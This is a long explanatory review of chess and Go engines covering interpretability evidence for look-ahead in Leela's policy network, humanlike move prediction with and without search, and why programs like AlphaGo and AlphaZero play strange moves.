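Most of what researchers know about the computation inside the pass also comes from puzzles. In one example from Jenner and colleagues, White sacrifices a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook on h4. A network could choose the knight move because it resembles sacrifices that worked in training, or it could do so by representing the rook move that follows. Jenner and colleagues looked for signs of the second process in T82's policy.

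T82's design made it practical to search for such signs. It is a transformer with 15 layers, and in each layer it keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Attention heads carry information between squares. If the network represents the rook move in advance, some trace of it might appear in the activations for h4.

The researchers began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500. They removed those that a much weaker Leela network could solve, since simple cues might be enough to solve them, and those that T82 got wrong. They also kept only puzzles in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious, so that the third move (the player's second) was predictable in principle.

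The first experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move but barely affected the weaker network's output. They ran T82 on both boards, then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered board's run into the original board's run. If the output changed sharply, the network had been relying on information stored at that square.

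The landing square of the third move, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Replacing its activations at layer 10 reduced the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the first move's landing square and the altered square, gave an average reduction of 0.55.

A second set of experiments traced how this information travels. One attention head in layer 12 often carries it from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million such connections, and setting this one to zero reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect. Other heads follow the movements of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. Stopping those heads from carrying information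 away from the third move's landing square reduced the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested.

Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that predicts a particular fact from the activations. It identified the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the information came from T82's training and not from the probe's own calculations.

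### Winning moves that the last layers override

Sandmann and colleagues found that T82 can represent a winning line and still not play it. They read a policy from each layer by skipping the layers after it, then had these players compete. Ratings rose from 993 at layer 5 to 1,117 at layer 11. Most of the improvement came after layer 11, with ratings of 1,670 at the second-to-last layer and 2,268 at the final output.

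The researchers collected puzzles in which the network ranks the correct move first in an earlier layer but not in its final output. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move, one that gives no check and captures nothing, instead of the correct one. The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on these puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, though somewhat weaker. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solves.

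In 63% of the puzzles, the correct move was still the top choice after the last attention step and lost its lead only in the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. Over the last few layers, the policy also moves toward safer play, giving more weight to protecting its own king and less to threatening the opponent's.

To test whether this shift causes the failures, Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations near the end of the network so that its policy put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 71.7% of the collected puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original network had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved.

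Those results support the explanation but don't fully rule out others. The same change solved 34% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Those cases had no visible solution to restore, so part of the gain may come from a general push toward attacking moves, which are often right in puzzles. The control trained on puzzle solutions is a reason not to assume that such a push would win more games.

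The tendency toward safer moves is useful overall. The final layer, where most of the overriding happens, adds about 600 Elo. It also affects the full engine. Compared with a policy read from the second-to-last layer, the final layer's policy makes search slower to find the correct move in puzzles the network gets wrong and faster in puzzles it gets right.

Leela's self-play search gives the correct move in these puzzles 93% of its visits on average, so the training objective doesn't favor the safe move. The positions probably never occurred in training, so the network applied a pattern that works in most games but fails here.

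Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a similar failure in the stronger Chessformer network that Miłosz and colleagues also used. In their example, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the policy gives that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They broke the network's computation into thousands of simpler features and measured the effect of switching off individual features.

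One feature marks White's own pawns. Switching it off for the g2 pawn, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%. Taking the pawn off the board had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave too much weight to defensive considerations connected with that pawn. They analyzed a single position in detail, and this kind of error is rare. In Miłosz and colleagues' tests, the same network missed only about 12 of 20,000 mates in one.

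### Is the raw policy only heuristics?

Memorized positions cannot account for a raw policy's strength. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network solved 95.4% of their test puzzles, although only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) also tested a network without search on positions unlike those it had trained on, and reports that it could combine familiar elements in new ways.

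Rules of thumb are harder to exclude, because a rich enough one can resemble look-ahead. A network that had learned thousands of mating patterns might mark the square where the rook will land as part of a pattern, without working out the moves in order. Jenner and colleagues' experiments make the simplest versions of this unlikely, since the changes that made T82 stop choosing the winning move barely affected the weaker network. But patching shows only what information the output depends on and where it is stored, and a probe shows only that the information can be read, so neither identifies the procedure that produced it.

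The evidence also comes mostly from one kind of position. In 83% of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects are generally much weaker in the other 17%, where the single connection in the layer 12 head matters less than the head's other connections combined. Jenner and colleagues suggest that some of the components they found may specialize in sacrifices. They make no claim about how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

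Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which is different from following one. Lin and colleagues offer indirect evidence. They listed the 100 most influential features behind each of the policy's two highest-rated moves and found that the lists overlapped by only 7% on average. When the network was confident in its choice, the overlap was below 2%, and switching off features behind one move had little effect on those behind the other. This looks more like scoring moves in parallel than like a search in which a discovery about one move redirects attention to another. However, many features have no clear interpretation, and Lin and colleagues studied only one network.

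A single pass also uses a fixed amount of computation, while a search can continue. The original Chessformer network solves 99.9% of mates in one, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. Adding layers may help only a little, since Ruoss and colleagues found that their networks stopped improving at about 16 layers when the total number of parameters was held constant.

Leela's policy therefore does more than apply heuristics. In at least some tactical positions, it represents future moves and relies on them to choose its current one. The evidence does not show that it runs a tree search internally. It is best described as combining a short look-ahead with learned heuristics, which sometimes override the look-ahead even when it is right.

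## Which mode plays more like a human

Most of the evidence suggests that how humanlike a program's play is depends far more on the games its network learned from than on whether it searches. If the network learned from human games, a little search can make its play slightly more human.

### Two measures of likeness

Most researchers measure how humanlike a program is by its move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from real games in which it picks the move the player made. In chess, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg leave out the first five moves by each side, which many players know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock. Several later studies do the same.

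Accuracy depends only on the program's first choice. Cross-entropy takes account of the probability it gave to the move actually played, even if that move was its third or tenth choice:

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the human's move in position $s_i$, $p$ is the probability the program gave it, and $n$ is the number of positions. A lower $H$ is better. Suppose two networks both match the human in half of the positions, giving the human's move 50% each time. In the other half, one gives the human's move 20% and the other gives it 1%. Their accuracy is the same, but their cross-entropies are 1.15 and 2.65. Some papers report perplexity, $e^H$, instead. A perplexity of 4 means the network's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely moves.

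No program can score 100%, because even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024, *Maia-2*). Both measures are also poor guides to strength, because a program can match a strong player on most moves and still lose each game through one blunder.

### Maia, and a search that made it worse

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia by dividing Lichess games into nine bands of 100 rating points, from 1100 to 1900, and training a separate network on 12 million games from each. They then tested every network on about 500,000 positions from each band. Each network predicted players' moves best close to the band it had learned from. The 1900 network had the highest accuracy, matching 52.9% of the moves of players in its own band, but it matched only 46% of the moves of 1100-rated players.

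Programs built to win were much worse at predicting human moves. Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of them, depending on its search depth and the players' ratings, and the best version of Leela matched 46%. Weakening these programs did not make them play more like people, because the mistakes they made were rarely the ones people make. Stockfish's deepest searches predicted the moves of players at almost all levels better than its shallower ones did, and a very early Leela network, only slightly better than random play, matched at most 26.3%.

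McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also gave Maia a small tree search of ten rollouts. Its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and more rollouts made no difference. Maia therefore plays without search, and this evidence suggests that this mode is more human.

### Search that stays close to human habits

A year later, researchers at Meta and two universities reached the opposite conclusion with the same networks in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021). They gave three of the Maia networks a search of 50 playouts (again, visits), and did the same with their own Go network, trained on about 73,000 professional games. They varied the exploration constant $c$ in PUCT. The prior here is a model of human play, so a large $c$ keeps the search close to human play.

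The table shows the percentage of human moves that each network matched. The last two rows give the share of points that the player with search scored against the same network without search, with both sides sampling moves from their probabilities.

| | No search | $c=10$ | $c=5$ | $c=2$ | $c=1$ | $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | **51.3** | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | **52.9** | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
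| Maia 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | **54.3** | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | **58.5** | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| Score, Maia 1900 | – | 72.2 | 79.5 | 88.0 | 92.2 | 94.4 |
| Score, Go | – | 73.2 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 94.6 | 96.4 |

Search made every network slightly better at predicting human moves at some settings, but the gains in strength were far larger. With $c=2$, the 1900 network predicted human moves better with search than without it, and scored 88% against the same network without search, a lead of about 350 Elo. Some of that lead comes from sampling moves at random, which makes the player without search blunder often. When both players kept more closely to their most likely moves, the one with search still scored 86.1%.

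Cross-entropy also improved, from 1.440 to 1.418 for the 1900 network and from 1.388 to 1.359 in Go. Jacob and colleagues could not calculate it from visit counts, because a search of 50 visits sometimes never tries the move the human played, which gives that move a probability of zero and makes the cross-entropy infinite. They used Grill and colleagues' exact solution instead, which never reduces a move's probability to zero.

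Suppose a position has two moves, with priors of 60% and 40%, and the less likely move is better. With about 50 visits, the search selects that move only if its expected score is higher by roughly 14 percentage points at $c=5$, 6 points at $c=2$ or 1.4 points at $c=0.5$. The best setting for predicting 1100-rated players therefore departs from the prior only for a large gain in expected score, while the best setting for 1900-rated players does so for a gain less than half as large. Jacob and colleagues likewise interpret the difference as stronger players planning more deeply and responding to smaller differences in value.

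Search with a penalty for leaving the prior is therefore a simple model of how people play: they think of moves by habit and sometimes overrule them after calculating. If the model is right, search should improve predictions of human moves more when players have longer to think, and it does. For 1900-rated players, it raised accuracy by 0.8 points in games with three minutes per side and by 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. The second figure has a standard error of about half a point, but the trend also appears at 1500. Search also helped each Maia network more when it was predicting players rated above its own band. Search therefore changes a policy in some of the same ways that people's play changes as they improve.

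The idea also works in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time and ordinary tree search doesn't apply. Jacob and colleagues designed a different search that explicitly penalizes straying from a human-trained policy. With a fairly strong penalty, the search predicted human moves as well as the policy alone did. One player using the search with that penalty scored 21.1% against six copies of the policy, compared with the 14.3% expected from a player of equal strength.

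### Why the two results differ

The weaker pull of the prior is unlikely to explain Maia's loss of accuracy, even though the table shows accuracy falling once $c$ is small enough. The pull is roughly $c/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of visits, so a search of ten visits stays close to the prior. With KataGo's constant of 1.1, ten visits would give about the same pull as $c=2.4$ in the table, where accuracy hardly drops for any network and rises for most. Ten visits would match the weakest pull in the table only with a constant of about 0.23. Even at that pull, the 1100 network lost 3.7 points and the 1900 network 0.8, both less than the 5 to 10 points that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg report.

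Bad value estimates are another possible cause, since a poor value head misleads the search and Maia's was trained only on the results of games between amateurs. But Jacob and colleagues used the value heads of the published Maia networks, and their search helped. Without search, their accuracy for the 1900 network was within half a point of the original figure, so the two teams were almost certainly testing much the same thing.

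The amount of search explains little either. With only ten visits, one odd evaluation can change the most-visited move, and the formula for the pull is only approximate. But these problems should fade as visits increase, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg saw no recovery with more rollouts.

The remaining possible explanations are details of the search itself, such as the value assigned to a move before its first visit, which Jacob and colleagues call an often-overlooked choice. They use the average value of the moves already tried in the position. A higher default would spend many of the ten visits on moves that no human would consider, while a low one would keep the visits on the policy's first choice and leave accuracy almost unchanged. The random noise used in self-play training could also reduce accuracy if it was left on. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg report neither their default nor their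 exploration constant, so the cause remains unknown.

Jacob and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they tested a range of settings in two games and show where accuracy starts to fall. The earlier result is still a useful warning that search can easily make a human-trained network play less like a human if its settings don't suit that purpose.

### Searching longer where people think longer

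People spend more effort on some moves than on others. They recapture a piece at once but may think for a minute before a sacrifice. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a program that varies its effort in a similar way. Its network learned from 91 million Lichess blitz games to predict the next move, the result and how many seconds a person would take. The predicted times correlate at 0.70 with the times players actually took. Allie does rollouts in proportion to the predicted time, averaging 50 per move.

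More rollouts would normally reduce the prior's influence. Zhang and colleagues cancel this effect by scaling the exploration constant with the square root of the number of rollouts. A longer search then improves Allie's estimates of each move's value without letting it depart further from human habits.

Search barely changed how often Allie matched human moves. Allie matched 55.7% of them without search and 55.9% with it, and the improvement came from moves by players rated about 2300 and above. A search with a fixed 50 rollouts also reached 55.9%.

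Results were very different in live games. Zhang and colleagues ran Maia and several versions of Allie on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 games against them. Each program was meant to match its opponent's level. The table shows how far each program's performance was from its opponents' ratings, averaged over 200-point rating bands, and how it performed against players rated about 2500.

| | Average error (Elo) | Largest error (Elo) | Performance against 2500-rated players |
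|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 336 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 2136 |
| Allie, 50 rollouts every move | 80 | 166 | 2318 |
| Allie, rollouts by predicted time | 49 | 95 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie played about 360 rating points below the strong players it was imitating. Search that followed human thinking time closed the gap, and it beat the fixed search by 210 points with the same average number of rollouts. On average, each program played fewer than 200 games per rating band, so differences of a few dozen points may be noise, but both of these differences are much larger.

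The two measures diverge because accuracy counts every move equally. A policy that matches strong players in quiet positions but misses one tactic per game loses most of its games, even though its accuracy barely drops. Similarly, players often said that Allie played like a person, but many also complained about its blunders late in the game. They knew they were facing a program, which makes their impressions harder to interpret.

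### Better networks

Much of the progress in predicting human moves has come without any search. Maia-2, by Tang and colleagues, replaces Maia's nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. On average it matched 53.3% of human moves, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia network on the same test. Perplexity, measured on another set of positions, fell from 4.67 to 4.07.

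Maia-2's predictions also change more sensibly with rating than those of the separate Maia networks. The probability of finding the right move should usually rise with the player's rating. It rose steadily in 27% of positions with Maia-2, but in only about 1% with the separate networks, because each was trained separately and the predictions of neighbouring networks could differ for no good reason.

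Monroe and colleagues' Maia-3 does better, matching 57.1% of moves on the test that Zhang and colleagues used for Allie. Even a version with 5 million parameters reached 55.4%, close to Allie's 55.7% with 355 million. Part of the gain comes from showing the network the seven previous positions as well as the current one. People follow plans, so their recent moves help predict the next one, even though the current position is in principle enough to choose the best move.

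A better network gained 1.4 points over Allie's policy, and search gained 0.2. The small gain from search is less surprising given that people calculated before they made the moves in the training data. A network that learns to predict those moves also learns some of the results of that calculation, much as a self-play policy learns from the results of searches. Search can add only what the network failed to learn, which should be greatest for players who calculate deeply.

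*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tested this on the highest-rated players. Its program, also called Matilda, has Stockfish evaluate Maia-3's 16 most likely moves. A small network then adjusts Maia-3's probabilities using those evaluations. The network is trained on human games, so it can learn when strong players choose the moves Stockfish rates highest and when they don't. For blitz players rated above 3000, move-prediction accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%.

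To isolate the effect of search, Carlson trained two copies of the model on the same data, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. The evaluations reduced cross-entropy by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000 and 9.6% for those above 3000. Replacing Stockfish with Leela's search gave almost the same figures for players rated up to 3000. The copy without an engine improved on Maia-3 by about half a percent, so extra training on elite games explains little of the gain. Carlson supplied no engine evaluations for players below 2500 and few for those between 2500 and 2800, so the small gains there don't show that search is useless for predicting their moves.

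Some high-rated online accounts belong to programs or to people who secretly use one. Carlson found that 76% to 98% of the positions in the unfiltered samples above 3000 came from declared programs or accounts that Lichess had flagged. Removing these left only 105 players in the top band. Any remaining cheats would make search look like a better model of people than it is.

In Go, KataGo's *Extra Networks* page offers a network trained to predict human moves across different ranks and historical periods, released in July 2024. Users normally load it alongside KataGo's usual network. The release notes for KataGo 1.15.0 describe a configuration that imitates players of 5 kyu, a middling amateur rank, and others that play in a human style at a strong level. Later versions also include a configuration that imitates top amateurs (9 dan) using search, and the human network can influence which moves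 that search explores.

Carlson combined this human-trained network with evaluations from a KataGo search, again training copies with and without the evaluations. For strong amateurs, search made no real difference, changing cross-entropy by −0.12% and +0.04%. For professionals, it reduced cross-entropy by 1.8% in games from 2014–15 and by 2.2% in games from 2025. The 2014–15 games predate superhuman Go programs, so those players could not have been cheating with one or repeating moves learned from one. The most likely explanation is that they had calculated some of the same things as the search.

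The lack of benefit for amateurs contrasts with Jacob and colleagues' results in chess, where search helped even at a rating of 1100, though only by 0.2 points. The two studies differ in the game, the prior and how they use search, so they don't establish a common skill level at which search starts to help.

### Self-play policies without search

All of these gains come from adding search to a network trained on human games. Removing search from a self-play network does not make it play like a human, because it learned from games that no human played.

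Tang and colleagues' test shows how large the difference in training is. It groups players by rating and gives the percentage of moves matched:

| | Up to 1600 | 1600–2000 | Over 2000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 40.4 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 40.0 | 44.3 | 47.8 | 44.0 |
| Maia 1500 | 50.8 | 52.6 | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| Maia-2 | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 | 53.3 |

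Leela matches human moves less often than Maia-2, by about nine points on average. That gap is several times the largest gain from search in Jacob and colleagues' main table. It is smaller for stronger players, as expected if good players and good programs agree more often on the best move. Many of Leela's matches are probably moves that almost anyone would find, such as recapturing a piece. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every program they compared did better when one move was clearly stronger than the rest.

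The gap is even wider in Go. Jacob and colleagues tested three self-play KataGo networks of increasing size on the professional games and found accuracies of about 35%, 43% and 43%. Their human-trained network reached 57.8% without search.

These are the closest available figures for Leela's and KataGo's raw policies, but neither set is a clean measurement, because the papers don't state how much search, if any, the programs used to choose moves. DeepMind's control experiment for AlphaGo Zero provides better evidence about the policies themselves. The network trained on human games predicted human moves better than the stronger self-play network did.

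Self-play networks share something with human play. When AlphaZero appeared, many commentators called its style more human than that of earlier engines. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the strongest Leela network chose the same move as Maia 1900 in 63% of positions and the same move as Stockfish in 47%. Leela's moves may therefore be closer to a typical strong amateur's than to a classical engine's, even though Leela predicts individual people's moves much less well than Maia does.

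None of these studies compares a single self-play network with and without search on the same human moves. The result of such a comparison is hard to guess. Search should make the program play more like people by correcting blunders that a competent player would also avoid, but less like them by finding good moves that few people would consider.

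## Where strange moves come from

The best-known example of a good move that few people would consider is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, then one of the world's strongest professionals. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Players had generally avoided such moves because they let the opponent take solid territory along the side. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the commentators almost unanimously said no human would play it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game.

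A program's move can look strange because it is sound but unfamiliar, because the program has a different objective from the one people assume, or because the move is a mistake. Search and training can each produce all three kinds.

### How AlphaGo came to play move 37

When DeepMind's engineers looked into AlphaGo, they put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Dean traces the figure to the human-trained policy that supplied AlphaGo's priors, so it is also roughly the prior that the search had to overcome. Without search, a program that always plays this policy's most probable move would not have played move 37.

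The evidence for the move came from two estimates of AlphaGo's chance of winning. One was from its value network, which had learned to predict winners from 30 million games of self-play. The other was from a simpler, faster policy that played some positions out to the end. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that these estimates must have been very high to outweigh such a low prior.

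In a long search, however, a small advantage can be enough for a move with a low prior to overtake the others. Suppose values run from 0 to 1, every familiar move averages 0.50, and the search assigns 0.50 to untried moves. Visits then spread in proportion to the priors, so a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 gets its first visit after about 10,000 visits. If it then averages 0.52, and $c$ is 1.1 as in KataGo, its PUCT score stays above the others' and it receives all of the next visits. It would overtake a rival with 4,000 visits after about 14,000 visits in all.

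A lower default value delays the first visit, as in the earlier three-move example. At 0.45, the search would first try the move after about 226,000 visits. A search of 1,600 visits, as in AlphaGo Zero's training games, would miss the move in either case unless random noise raised its prior. AlphaGo used different settings in the game, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

Chance may also have played a part. Bailey points out that the fast policy sampled its moves at random, so the same trained program might not have chosen move 37 every time.

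Lee said he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities until this move convinced him that it was creative. Hassabis (2026) also calls the move creative in *From games to biology and beyond*. Dean's view is closer to that of the DeepMind engineer who described AlphaGo as "a very, very simple program". These views are compatible because the search needed only a value estimate that didn't come from human habits and enough visits to act on it, without any special procedure for originality.

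### Would a self-play policy choose it without search?

AlphaGo's policy network rated move 37 as unlikely because the network had learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero and its successors learned only from self-play, so their training data doesn't tie their priors to human custom. If one of their policy heads ranked move 37 first, the network would play it without search.

No published figure seems to exist for the probability that a later network assigns to this move. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen's KataGo measurements of this position cover all moves together, so they don't show whether the search was shifting toward move 37 or away from it.

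Self-play does have a way of turning an unlikely move into a habit, which starts when the noise in the root priors gives the move an early visit. Wu noticed that this first evaluation can be poor even for a good move, in which case the search drops it. KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of visits to any move at the root that has received at least one:

$$n_{\text{forced}} = \sqrt{2\,P(a)\,N}$$

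Here $P(a)$ is the prior after adding noise, and $N$ is the number of visits so far. Suppose a move starts with a prior of 1 in 10,000 and noise raises it to 2.5%. A 600-visit search will then give the move at least five visits. If those visits return good evaluations, the search adds more beyond the guaranteed minimum, and training raises the probability the policy gives the move.

These increases compound over repeated rounds of training. The network also generalizes, so it may give similar moves higher probability in positions that were never searched.

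Search may therefore be necessary to discover a strange move but not to play it later. KataGo's self-play networks match professional moves at a low rate, which fits the idea that training makes the policy itself less human, although that test may have included some search. AlphaGo's policy was humanlike, and its strange moves came from the value estimates and the search. In a self-play program, much of the strangeness is probably already in the policy before any search.

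### Giving away points when ahead

Google DeepMind describes AlphaGo's value network as predicting the winner of the game, so a win by half a point is worth as much to AlphaGo as a win by fifty. Half-point margins are possible in Go because the player who moves second usually receives 7.5 extra points as compensation, with the half point included to rule out ties.

Suppose one move gives a 99% chance of winning by half a point and another gives a 98% chance of winning by twenty. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the expected values are 0.98 and 0.96, so the program plays the first move. This looks weak to someone watching the score, because the program gives up 19.5 points to raise its chance of winning by one percentage point.

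Wu observes that strong human players also prefer simple moves when winning and complicated ones when losing. But a program that maximizes only its chance of winning will give up any number of points for any improvement in that chance, even one smaller than the error in its estimate.

The program may also lose points without gaining any safety. If twenty moves all have a value close to 1, differences of a few points hardly affect PUCT. The search then spreads its visits roughly according to the priors, and small errors in the value head can determine which move is played. The policy has learned from searches with the same objective, so its training does little to favor saving points either. Turning search off should therefore not prevent slack play, though it may change which points the program gives away.

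Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) write in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* that AlphaZero similarly does not favor quick wins over slow ones in chess, or one drawing move over another. A person who sees a winning program shuffle its pieces may look for a plan that doesn't exist.

KataGo's remedy is to give some value to the margin as well. Wu added the term mainly to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for playing handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. For a final margin of $x$ points, the score term is

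$$u_{\text{score}}(x) = c_{\text{score}}\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

where $b$ is the width of the board and $x_0$ is the margin that the network expects at the start of the search. The constant $c_{\text{score}}$ was 0.5 early in KataGo's main training run and 0.4 after the first two days. The search maximizes the sum of this term and the usual 1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

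The table applies the formula to the two moves above, with $c_{\text{score}} = 0.5$, a 19-by-19 board and an expected margin of ten points. In this example, each move either wins by a fixed margin or loses by half a point.

| | Value of winning | Score term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% chance, wins by 0.5 | 0.980 | −0.148 | 0.832 |
| 98% chance, wins by 20 | 0.960 | 0.148 | 1.108 |

The preference has reversed. With these numbers, the program would choose the twenty-point win even if its chance of winning were only 87%, giving up considerable safety for extra points that don't affect who wins. The effect should be smaller in actual play, because KataGo averages the score term over a range of possible margins, which flattens the curve.

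The arctangent limits how much the program gains from extra points. On this board, the first 20 points above the expected margin add 0.26 to the total, while the next 80 add only 0.18. KataGo resets $x_0$ at the start of each search, which keeps the steepest part of the curve near the current expectation, so giving up points still lowers the total when the program is far ahead. Wu describes the purpose as rewarding simple and likely gains without encouraging the program to gamble on large, unlikely ones.

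### Concepts extracted from AlphaZero

Slack moves have a simple explanation, but a sound, unfamiliar move may depend on knowledge that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such knowledge from AlphaZero's chess network and teach it to grandmasters.

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction in the network's activations. To find one, they take a position and compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with a worse line from the same tree. They then look for a direction along which the preferred line always scores at least as high:

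$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

Here $v$ is the concept, $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are a layer's activations after $t$ moves of the better and worse lines, and $T$ is the number of moves compared. Minimizing $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, favours solutions in which most entries are zero. If a plan is meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers also add worse lines that branch off later, which narrows the possible directions for $v$. They skip pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

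To decide which layers to examine, they ran 17,184 positions through the network, first from AlphaZero's games and then from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent directions the activations covered in each layer. The activations from AlphaZero's games covered more directions in the last layer of the network's main stack and in a layer of the policy head. The board positions themselves were more varied in the grandmasters' games, so variety in the positions doesn't explain the difference.

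The candidate concepts then had to pass two filters:

- **Teachability.** Another AI system, which did not already know the concept, had to get better at positions that use it after training on examples.
- **Novelty.** The direction had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

In one example of a surviving concept, White's queen and rooks are aimed at Black's weakened king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but Schut and colleagues report that it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

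The researchers tested four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, on positions that used the concepts. They then showed the grandmasters AlphaZero's moves in example positions and tested them again. After this teaching, the grandmasters' choices matched AlphaZero's more often, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans.

This is good evidence that some of AlphaZero's strange moves follow patterns that people can learn. It is weaker evidence that the grandmasters became better players, because the test measured agreement with AlphaZero, not game results. Only four grandmasters took part, and some of their gain may have come from learning to expect quiet regrouping moves in this kind of puzzle. The teachability filter also limits the finding, since it excluded any strange moves without a learnable pattern.

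The method does not cleanly separate search from training. It uses search to decide which line is better, but the concept lies in the network's activations, where a single forward pass could use it. That suggests the weights hold some of the unfamiliar knowledge, although Schut and colleagues' grandmaster test doesn't show that the raw policy would find the moves.

Much of what AlphaZero learned is familiar. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts, though it had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues report that the new concepts often combine known ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles. They suggest that AlphaZero formed its own associations between ideas and positions, rather than the ones people learn.

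Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that the representations in a 270-million-parameter chess transformer become less human with depth. The early layers encode ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, while the deeper layers reach only 50–65%. The paper describes the deeper representations as alien. A simpler possibility is that, by the later layers, the network has already used these concepts to choose a move and no longer has to keep them in a readable form.

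### Human play after 2016

If a strange move is sound, people should be able to adopt it and benefit. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, tested this by using a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They found that after superhuman programs appeared, professionals played better and more often made novel moves, meaning moves not seen in earlier games. According to Scientific American, these novel moves contributed more to quality than known ones. The researchers thought memorized sequences were unlikely to explain the increase in novelty.

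The review *Computers and chess masters* describes further evidence that the programs caused the improvement. In one study, the quality of professional moves was fairly stable until a free program became available in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years, about two points higher, with younger players improving most. Another study compared Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, with players who had it. The army players showed no significant improvement.

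These gains are small, and their meaning is disputed. TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player who trains with these programs, argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025) that Shin and colleagues' data point to a minimal effect on human performance. The judge is also a program, so players who copy its preferences will score better whether or not they understand the moves. The army comparison helps show that access to the programs mattered, but it doesn't show what the players learned from them.

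Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in opening moves. This doesn't necessarily contradict Shin and colleagues, because Beheim's analysis concentrates on the first two moves of each game. People had already spent centuries exploring the reasonable choices for those moves, and an idea like move 37 would not show up in them.

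Human and program moves had also been converging before AlphaGo. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites an analysis of 300 years of human games in which players' moves increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The match rate rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became publicly available. The earlier rise suggests that people were finding some of the same moves on their own.

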